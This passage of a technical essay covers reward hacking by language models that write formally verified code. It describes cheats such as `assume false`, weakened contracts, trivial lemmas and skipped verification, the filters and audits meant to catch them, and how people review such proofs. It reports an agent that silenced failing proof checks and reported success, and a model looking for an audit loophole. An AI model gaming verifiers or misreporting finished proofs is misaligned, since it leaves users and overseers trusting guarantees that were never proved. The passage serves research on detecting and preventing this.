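Training on this group makes both cheats more likely and the correct loop less likely. This is usually called reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the work the reward was supposed to measure. The model only has to produce `assume false` once by chance for training to make it more common, even on tasks the model could have solved properly.

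The abstract of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in training models on a verifier's verdict, though its verifiers check logic puzzles, not programs. Models had to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some instead listed the direction of each train, and a checker that tested only the answers for those trains accepted the list. Training with this checker produced the shortcut, while training with a stricter checker that also required the answer to work on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle eliminated it.

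### When accepted programs become examples

Cheats can also spread through self-training, in which a model writes programs, a verifier filters them, and the accepted ones become examples for the next round. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) used this method in *AlphaVerus* because there was so little Verus code to learn from. They had Llama 3.1 70B translate 562 DafnyBench programs into Verus, making 256 attempts at each program and then trying to repair the failures. Later prompts included examples chosen at random from the accepted translations. The model's weights never changed, but its output in each round depended on what the system had accepted before.

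With so many attempts, even rare cheats turn up. If a model wrote `assume(false)` in one attempt out of 100, it would have about a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. If the model could not translate a program properly, Verus would accept only the attempts containing the cheat.

Aggarwal and colleagues therefore put a filter with three parts between Verus and the pool:

- A text search rejects `assume(false)`, the attribute that hides code from Verus, and trivial preconditions.
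- A language model compares the translation with the Dafny original and judges whether the specification and the algorithm match. The filter rejects the translation if enough of the model's repeated judgements are negative.
- A second prompt asks the model to exploit the specification by writing a trivial program that satisfies it, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts any of 32 attempts, the filter discards the translation.

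The third part would reject a translation of `Max` with the contract `ensures 0 <= m`. It could also catch a missing `forall` clause, because the model can try `m := a[0]` too. The constant programs that Breen and colleagues tried could not catch that omission.

To test the filter, Aggarwal and colleagues removed it and ran the process again on 100 programs. At first, the model wrote only one program with `assume(false)`, but after that program entered the pool, the model soon used the statement in every program. The number of accepted translations kept rising while the number of correct ones levelled off. When the researchers blocked `assume(false)`, the model then used trivial specifications and a rarely used setting that permits infinite loops.

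This is the most direct evidence that accepting cheats in program verification leads to more of them, because the same system ran with and without the filter. But the evidence comes from one older model that learned only from examples in its prompt.

With the filter, the system translated 247 programs, about 45 percent of the total. Adding some of these translations to the prompts of another model, GPT-4o, raised its success rate on 85 functions in a separate benchmark from 27.1 to 37.7 percent. If many of the translations had been cheats, GPT-4o would presumably have imitated those too.

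### Partial credit with fixed counts

Ma and colleagues change the model's weights using GRPO, with a reward designed to deal with two problems. The model may cheat, and it learns nothing from a pass-or-fail verdict when every attempt in a group fails, because all the rewards are then equal and no attempt has an advantage.

Their model works as an agent for up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, run the program, check its own file for forbidden changes and submit more than once. Only its best submission counts. The reward depends on the verifier's result, so the model gains nothing by claiming that its program verifies.

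A reward can give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that a submission proves, but it is hard to decide what to divide by. To rank unfinished programs for repair, AlphaVerus takes the number of functions that verify, subtracts 0.1 for each error and 0.03 for each warning, and divides by the total number of functions. A file containing only a failed `max` with one error scores (0 - 0.1) / 1 = -0.1. If the model adds nine trivial lemmas, the score rises to (9 - 0.1) / 10 = 0.89, with no progress on `max`. AlphaVerus uses this score only to choose what to repair next, but using the same formula as a reward would teach models to write trivial lemmas.

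Ma and colleagues avoid this by counting the obligations before the model starts. For a task where the model writes both code and proof, they remove the implementation, run the verifier on what is left and count the open obligations in each of the five categories described earlier. Let N be the count for a category, e the number of failures in that category for a submission, and w the category's weight. Then

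```
r  =  max(0, N - e) / N
Ω  =  (sum of w × r) / (sum of w)
```

where the sums include only categories with N above 0. They call Ω the obligation ratio. It lies between 0 and 1, and a program that does not compile gets 0.

`Max` without its body leaves two postconditions unproved, so N is 2 for postconditions and 0 for the other categories. The correct loop without its `exists` invariant leaves one postcondition unproved, so r is 1/2 and Ω is 0.5. Adding `invariant true` to the loop adds no reward, because N was fixed before the invariant existed.

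The weights matter when a task has several categories. For writing code, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has two postconditions and four safety obligations, and a submission fails one of each, then

```
Ω  =  (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.5)  =  0.58
```

With equal weights, a model could earn most of the credit by proving easy obligations and leave the postcondition unproved. When the code is given and the model adds only proof annotations, invariants have a weight of 1 and postconditions 0.5, because the task is to find the invariants.

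### Hidden probes

For tasks that require only annotations, Ma and colleagues also have a reference proof, and they use its annotations as probes that the model never sees. They insert each one into the model's program as an assertion, at the same point as in the reference proof, and use the verifier to check whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

In `Max`, one probe would be the invariant that some element before index `i` equals `m`. If the model has written only the other two invariants, the probe fails, which lowers Ω.

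The probe must be a separate assertion. If it were an extra loop invariant, Dafny would assume it at the start of each iteration while proving it at the end. The `exists` clause would then pass even if the model had written no invariants. Ma and colleagues tested both arrangements on programs with meaningless invariants. Most probes passed when inserted as invariants, but when they were inserted as separate assertions, only about a third as many passed.

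They discard any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations. This removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most DafnyBench tasks with none, so the probes matter mainly for harder programs.

### A gap in the partial credit

Fixed counts do not prevent every false gain. Dafny assumes an assertion even after failing to prove it, so a failed assertion can hide a failed postcondition. In an episode that Ma and colleagues print in full, the model added an assertion that Dafny could not prove. The error at the postcondition disappeared, and the ratio rose from 0.67 to 1, although Dafny had proved nothing new.

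A failed invariant can have the same effect. In another episode, the task was to find two array elements with a given sum. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, and this array was not sorted. The program scored 1 because its unproved invariants implied the postconditions. The model's last program used a correct method but lacked some annotations, and scored only 0.67 by itself.

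By the same arithmetic, a `Max` that returns 0 and ends with `assert false` should score 1, twice as much as the correct loop with one missing invariant. The check for forbidden constructs would probably not reject it, since it accepted an `assert false` in the first of those two programs. The damage is limited because such a program never verifies, and a finished proof scores much more.

### The audit and the score

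Every submission also goes through a two-part audit. The specification check compares the submission's contracts and type declarations with the given ones, as the checkers described earlier do. The model may add an assertion inside a method but not a precondition. The proof check searches for three kinds of constructs: unchecked assumptions, statements without proofs (such as axioms and admitted lemmas), and directives that exclude code from verification. It ignores comments and allows constructs that were already in the task.

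The full score is

```
s  =  Ω  -  1 × [audit failed]  -  3 × [proof check failed]
         +  2 × [verified and proof intact]
```

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In this formula, "audit failed" refers to the specification check.

The last term is ambiguous, but according to the appendix on the audit, a submission that fails either check counts as rejected by the verifier, so it loses the bonus and receives the penalty. If "proof intact" referred only to the proof check, a program that verifies after weakening its contract would keep the bonus and score up to 1 - 1 + 2 = 2, but the main text gives such programs a score between -1 and 0. In one logged episode, the model submitted an almost empty file, which the verifier accepted, with a ratio of 0.4. The submission scored 0.4 - 1 = -0.6, which is consistent with the appendix; with the bonus, it would have scored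 1.4.

These are the scores for `Max`:

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| complete proof, contract unchanged | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| correct loop, one of two postconditions proved | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `forall` postcondition deleted, `m := a[0]` | 1 - 1 | 0 |
| no submission | fixed penalty | -1.5 |
| `m := 0; assume false;` | 1 - 3 | -2 |

A model that cannot finish the proof scores highest by submitting what it has, lower by submitting nothing, and lowest by adding an assumption. The penalty for submitting nothing was necessary because most early submissions scored close to 0. Without it, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first 20 training steps.

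The altered contract gets the same score as an honest attempt that proves nothing, so it does not rank below every honest attempt, contrary to the paper's claim. This can matter because GRPO uses only the score differences within a group. For the four attempts at the start of this section, the new scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and -2, which give advantages of about +0.9, +0.4, +0.4 and -1.7. The correct loop now has the highest advantage and `assume false` has by far the lowest, but the altered contract's advantage is still positive because `assume false` pulls down the group's average. This effect should fade once `assume false` becomes rare.

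A submission that contains an assumption can score below -2 if it also fails the specification check. In one logged episode, the task came from a course exercise with an impossible contract. A method had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between `x` and `y` whenever `y - x > 2`, but no perfect square lies strictly between 4 and 8. The model explained this in a comment and added `assume false`. It had also dropped a method from the file, so both penalties applied, and the score was 1 - 1 - 3 = -3.

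The model had disclosed its assumption, but the reward is the same for disclosed and hidden assumptions. Unlike *Vero*, the reward also does not count a proof of impossibility as an answer. Without cheating, the model could have scored at most 1 here, by leaving the method unproved.

Large penalties can also distort training. Ma and colleagues first used a method that trains a second model to predict the reward. The second model learned to predict the penalties, which are easy to spot from the text of a program, but largely ignored the obligation ratio. The training reward rose while the share of new programs that verified fell. They switched to GRPO, which doesn't need a second model to predict the reward.

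They audit the submitted program rather than the model's reasoning because they expect that penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating would teach models to hide the cheating (Baker et al., 2025).

### Results with and without the graded reward

The main experiment trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, to write both code and proofs. During training, a second copy of the model, already trained to write annotations, could try to complete each submission's proof. The submission received the higher of the original and completed versions' scores, and the completed version went through the same audit.

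On 124 DafnyBench programs kept out of training, the results were:

| Training | Verified |
|---|---|
| none | 66.1% |
| fine-tuning on reference proofs | 53.2% |
| reinforcement learning, reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0% |
| reinforcement learning, graded reward | 93.5% |

Training with the graded reward produced 116 verified programs, and training with the binary reward produced 88. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same 124 programs, which slightly inflates every trained model's score, but a gap of 28 programs is too large for this to explain. Without the second model's help, the model trained with the graded reward still reached 88.7 percent. When the code was given and the model added only annotations, the two rewards led to nearly equal results, at 76.7 and 75.2 percent.

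Both rewards used the audit, so this comparison doesn't measure the audit's value. The binary reward was 1 only if a submission verified and passed the audit. All four attempts at `Max` would get 0 under that reward, so the model would learn nothing from the group, while the graded reward favours the correct loop. The 22-point gap therefore measures the effect of the graded score, including its penalties for cheating, since the binary reward gives cheating the same 0 as any other failure.

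### How often the audit fired

Before training, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run and was close to zero by the end for the 35B model. On code generation for SWE-Proof, the benchmark based on real Python projects, the failure rate ended at 0.4 percent.

The early figures include rejections for reasons other than cheating. In the printed episodes, the audit also rejected a program in which the model had replaced a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop, and another into which the model had pasted its reasoning. Part of the decline may therefore come from models formatting their answers better and following instructions more closely.

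Ma and colleagues report no run without the audit, so they do not show what their model would have learned without it. Training on the same tasks with the graded score but no audit would show this. For now, the best evidence that such a run would go wrong comes from running AlphaVerus without its filter and from the puzzle experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*.

The trained model's most common failure was running out of turns. In one example, it submitted 18 versions of a proof and kept repeating equivalent assertions. It had found the missing step but could not get Dafny to accept it. It ended with a score of 1 and no assumptions, so running the verifier would show that the proof was unfinished.

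### Constructs that the audit does not list

The specification check compares a submission with a known original, but the proof check relies on a list of constructs for each language. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proof check is only as good as that list.

As described earlier, Dafny's verifier accepts the correct `Max` with its loop body deleted, and only compilation produces an error. A missing loop body is not an assumption statement, a lemma without a proof or a directive to skip verification, so it does not clearly belong to any of the three families. If the list omits missing loop bodies, the submission scores 3, the same as a complete proof.

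Such an omission is more serious in training than in a single check. The DafnyBench run included more than 16,000 training episodes. If an episode contained an unlisted construct that worked, the episode would receive the highest possible score, and GRPO would make the construct more common. The model in the impossible exercise had begun to look for such a construct. After the audit rejected `assume false`, it considered whether a plain `assume` might pass, because its instructions named only the other form. It ran out of space before submitting anything.

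The low rate of audit failures cannot rule this out, because a cheat that the audit misses counts as a success. But the model trained only on Dafny also improved on Verus programs, from 17.2 to 36.6 percent, which is some evidence against it, since a trick that works only in Dafny would not have helped there. Compiling the accepted programs and testing them on ordinary inputs would be a more direct check and would expose the missing loop body at once.

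### Weak contracts in training

The audit protects the given contract even when it is too weak. That weakness matters more when models write the code as well as the proof. Ma and colleagues remove the code from nearly all of the DafnyBench programs. If the binary search discussed earlier is among them, a body that returns -2 without searching earns the full 3 points and passes both parts of the audit.

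A few such tasks might teach a model to look for the easiest program that a contract allows. The model in the puzzle experiment took this kind of shortcut when, without tampering with the checker, it gave an answer that met the checker's conditions but not their purpose. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted programs rely on a weak contract, so the 93.5 percent may include some that do not do what the task writers wanted. Screening the tasks with an exploit prompt like AlphaVerus's could remove many of the worst contracts before training starts.

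When the model writes the contract, there is also no independent set of obligations to count, so the `Max` that returns 0 under `ensures 0 <= m` would pass as a complete proof. The reward therefore has to judge the contract as well as the proof, for example by testing whether the contract rejects wrong answers, as Post2Exe does. The model can still learn to exploit any wrong answer that those tests omit.

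## What a human reviewer has to check

In ordinary code review, a person reads the code and tries to work out whether it is correct. A verified program comes with a proof that the verifier has already checked. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Research notes published by zkSecurity, for example, give the Lean specification of an instruction that adds two numbers, followed by 20 lines of proof needed only by Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks finished proofs.

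A reviewer can skip a proof only after some tool has searched it for assumptions. The reviewer still has to read the specification, the definitions it uses, the assumptions, and the boundary with unverified code. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a similar list for a C implementation of a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with proofs written mostly by language models. It adds a check that the security theorem gives a useful bound on an attacker's chance of success. A bound of 100 percent would be useless because it is true of any scheme.

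### 180 million lines of proof

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported a project too large for anyone to read. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. The landmark 2005 computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

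Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where the tests pass data to a library. Fuzz tests feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proved property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB.

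A reviewer would therefore read the 239 specifications, the fuzz tests behind them, and the models of the processor and operating system that the proofs rely on. How much each theorem guarantees depends on what its fuzz test checks. Suppose a fuzz test calls `Max` on arrays made from arbitrary bytes. The version that returns 0 never crashes, so a proof in this style would succeed. If the test also asserted that no element exceeds the result, the theorem would cover that assertion, and nobody could prove it for this version.

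The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that the guarantees hold for single-threaded, statically linked programs on RISC-V, a processor design, in a modelled Linux environment. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs do not cover faulty hardware. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and these theorems do not apply to the same library compiled for one of them, because the machine code is different.

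As Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, verifying compiled code means the reviewer no longer has to trust the compiler, and one model of the machine replaces separate models of C, Rust and every other source language. However, the proofs are longer. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

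Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which is probably why nobody had found it.

### Security software in SPARK

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), of the German security company secunet, had AI agents write cryptographic and network software in SPARK, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. The human supervisor directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations in the collection. Of these, 5,039 come from a hash map whose code and contracts people had written, and the rest come from the agents' code.

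The obligations in that total cover very different properties. For the hash functions, AES encryption and the X25519 key-exchange function, GNATprove proved that the code computes what a mathematical model requires. For every post-quantum scheme (cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers) and for the network protocols, it proved only the absence of run-time errors. That doesn't show that the results are correct, so a `Max` that always returns 0 would also pass.

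While writing the first version of the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some of the checks, so it silenced them with `pragma Assume` and reported success. Human review caught this, and the agent's instruction file now forbids it. The agent stopped using `pragma Assume` in this way but then excluded code from proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

Philipp relies on written instructions and human review, rather than a ban on the setting, to prevent this, because the network socket code legitimately needs it. A list of approved exclusions, like the audit report for the Dafny repository described earlier, would allow the socket code and flag any new exclusions.

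GNATprove reported failed checks while the agents worked, and the agents sorted them into real bugs, missing contracts, weak invariants and solver limits. Philipp doesn't say how many were real bugs, and focuses more on two bugs that the prover missed.

The first was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest size. In known-answer tests, the code's output matched the published values for that size but not for the larger ones. The proof of FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so the encoder's output had no formal specification, although Philipp calls this case a correct proof of a wrong specification.

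The second was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. SSH derives each key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. GNATprove accepted the code, and the opening handshake worked because it doesn't use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet failed when the program exchanged data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had tested its own client against its own server, both would have made the same swap and the packets would have decrypted correctly.

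Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. Philipp acknowledges that nobody audited the generated tests separately and suggests having independent agents write the code and the tests from the same standard.

Some requirements cannot go into a contract about outputs. If decryption takes longer with some keys than with others, an attacker can learn something about the key by timing the decryption, even though every result is correct. Philipp used TIMECOP and dudect to give the agent a pass-or-fail check for these timing differences. Even the most thoroughly proved parts depend on an unverified compiler, and the sockets and the source of random numbers are outside SPARK.

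ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and cost 150 euros in API charges. FrodoKEM alone took roughly six hours. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version, which is 40 times as long. Counting the time spent on review and the instruction file reduces the ratio to about 20. The comparison involves only one developer, and Philipp presents it only as an illustration.

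### Rubrics, templates and audits

The F\* team organises its work with agents around rubrics, templates and audits. A rubric is the standard for judging a solution. A template is an example or hint that shows the agent what a good solution looks like. An audit covers whatever the rubric leaves out.

Their first example is a lemma that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A Dafny version would look like this:

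```dafny
function Reverse<T>(s: seq<T>): seq<T>
{
  if |s| == 0 then [] else Reverse(s[1..]) + [s[0]]
}

lemma ReverseTwice<T>(s: seq<T>)
  ensures Reverse(Reverse(s)) == s
```

The agent must write the body of the lemma. The lemma's statement is the rubric, so the verifier can do the grading. The task is simple, so the template needs little more than hints such as how to run the verifier. The audit includes checking whether the agent changed a definition. If `Reverse` returned its argument unchanged, the lemma would still be true and very easy to prove. The F\* team therefore suggests also proving that the reverse of 1, 2, 3 is 3, 2, 1, which is false under that definition.

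The method reportedly also works at a larger scale, on a pull request of 253 commits that changed hundreds of files. Experts had written the rubric as F\* types, so the type checker rejects code that does not meet it. Proofs already in the repository served as templates. The types do not limit running time, so the audit included measuring the speed of the generated C code. A reviewer could concentrate on the types instead of hundreds of files, but writing those types required enough knowledge of the project and F\*.

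*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour. The team's agents produced thousands of lines of machine-checked code, including new data structures for a standard library, a translation of unverified code, and old proofs moved to new frameworks. The human expert described each problem in English, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote, and occasionally supplied an invariant. The researchers call their account anecdotal. All five work at Microsoft Research and Swamy is one of F\*'s developers, so the report is not independent evidence for their method.

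The translation task probably needs the most careful review. The agents inferred its specification from existing code, so a bug in that code can become part of the specification.

### A review order

A reviewer of a single submission can work through five questions:

1. Who wrote each clause of the specification?
2. What did the model add or change?
3. What does the proof take on trust?
4. Which wrong output does the contract still allow?
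5. What runs unverified?

The first three checks are quick if the reviewer has a comparison of the two files and a list of assumptions. The fourth takes thought, and it helps if the reviewer already knows which clauses nobody has read before.

Suppose a programmer gave an agent the signature of `Max` and its precondition, and asked in English for the largest element. The agent returned this file, which Dafny verifies without errors or warnings:

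```dafny
method {:extern} Log(m: int)

method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 < k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  var i := a.Length - 1;
  m := a[i];
  while i > 1
    invariant 0 <= i < a.Length
    invariant forall k :: i <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    i := i - 1;
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
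  }
  assume {:axiom} exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m;
  Log(m);
}
```

The file contains an unproved assumption, a weak clause, and a bug in the loop that the weak clause hides.

The reviewer has to check who wrote each clause. The programmer wrote the signature and the `requires` line, but the agent wrote both `ensures` lines, so the reviewer can judge those lines only against the English request.

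Comparing the file with the original shows that the agent left the signature and precondition unchanged and that there is no `modifies` clause. Besides the postconditions, the agent added `Log`, the code, two invariants and an `assume`. The reviewer can skip the invariants because Dafny has proved them.

**Assumptions in the proof.** `dafny audit` lists the `assume`, even though `{:axiom}` suppressed the warning. The assumption repeats the second postcondition, so Dafny has not proved that `m` comes from the array. When the reviewer changes `assume {:axiom}` to `assert`, Dafny reports an error. The fact is true here, but its proof is missing. Adding the same `exists` condition as a loop invariant completes the proof, and the audit no longer lists an assumption.

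`Max` is still wrong. To see why, the reviewer can write out the postconditions for an array of three elements. The first has a range that starts with `0 < k`, so it requires `a[1] <= m` and `a[2] <= m` but doesn't limit `a[0]`. The second requires `m` to be one of the three elements. For `[7, 3, 5]`, the answer 5 satisfies both, although the maximum is 7.

The program returns 5 because the loop stops before it reaches index 0. A small proof-oriented test on [5, 3, 7] would not have caught the bug, because the largest element comes last. Once the reviewer changes `0 < k` to `0 <= k`, Dafny rejects the postcondition. Changing the loop test to `i > 0` then repairs the code.

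`Log` is external, so Dafny doesn't verify it, and the audit omits it because it has no contract. Dafny assumes that it returns and doesn't modify existing objects. `Log` receives a number rather than the array, so it is unlikely to reorder the elements, as an external sort might. But if the array holds salaries, the highest one ends up in a log file, and `Max`'s contract doesn't forbid that. The reviewer also has to check whether any unverified code calls `Max`, because it could pass an empty array.

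### Faults that reviewers miss

This kind of review saves work only if the specification is easier to check than the code. That is true for `Max`, and in AutoCLRS the specifications are a small part of the library. But a typical SWE-Proof specification is more than a hundred lines long, and reading that much logic may take longer than reading the Python change it describes. None of these projects measured reading time separately.

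Keles objects that people can easily confirm a bug report, while the definitions and models behind a proof are hard to check. A proof makes a claim about every input, so one mistake in a definition can undermine all of it. He also thinks readers used to have good reasons to trust the specifications of well-known verified systems, because the researchers' reputations depended on them, other experts reviewed them, and people built further systems on them, although they still found bugs. Agents now produce far more proofs than that process can handle.

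He would like people to state which properties they proved and what they trusted, instead of calling software "formally verified". The Ethereum Foundation does something like this for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The foundation's list of trusted parts includes the RISC-V model, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms or hypotheses.

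A faulty statement can also look right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false step becomes provable. A reader who compared the two formulas with the original would find no difference, because the fault is in the type of x. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but anyone can check the example by hand.

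No controlled experiment seems to have measured how often people notice a faulty contract in Dafny, Verus, F\* or SPARK. The closest evidence is from VeriContest, where 73 of the reviewed specifications, or about 7 percent, turned out to be too weak. This is the share of specifications still faulty after review. Calculating the share of faults that reviewers catch would also require the number of drafts that were faulty before review. The VeriFast study showed that experts do not always agree on what a fault is.

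A language model can be a second reader, though models also overlook faults in specifications, as Verus-SpecGym showed. Telling the model which property to look for may help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5, reviewing the code as an agent, found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also stated the rule. These were bugs in code, so the result may not carry over to specifications.

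Testing can expose faults in a specification that readers miss. In another part of the Anthropic project, described by OpenNET, Claude produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. Because CPython is an ordinary program, somebody had to describe its behaviour in Verus for the proof, and that description could be wrong. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 programs that differed were known edge cases.

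Generating specifications mechanically also reduces how much a reviewer has to read. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a Rocq program and produces the theorem that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy. A reviewer can then check the generator once instead of reading every theorem. Philipp similarly proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications. With one for SSH, GNATprove could have caught the swapped values. Both ideas depend on an authoritative original, such as an existing program or a published standard. A request in English for the largest element has no formal original, so somebody still has to read `0 < k` and notice that it leaves out the first element.
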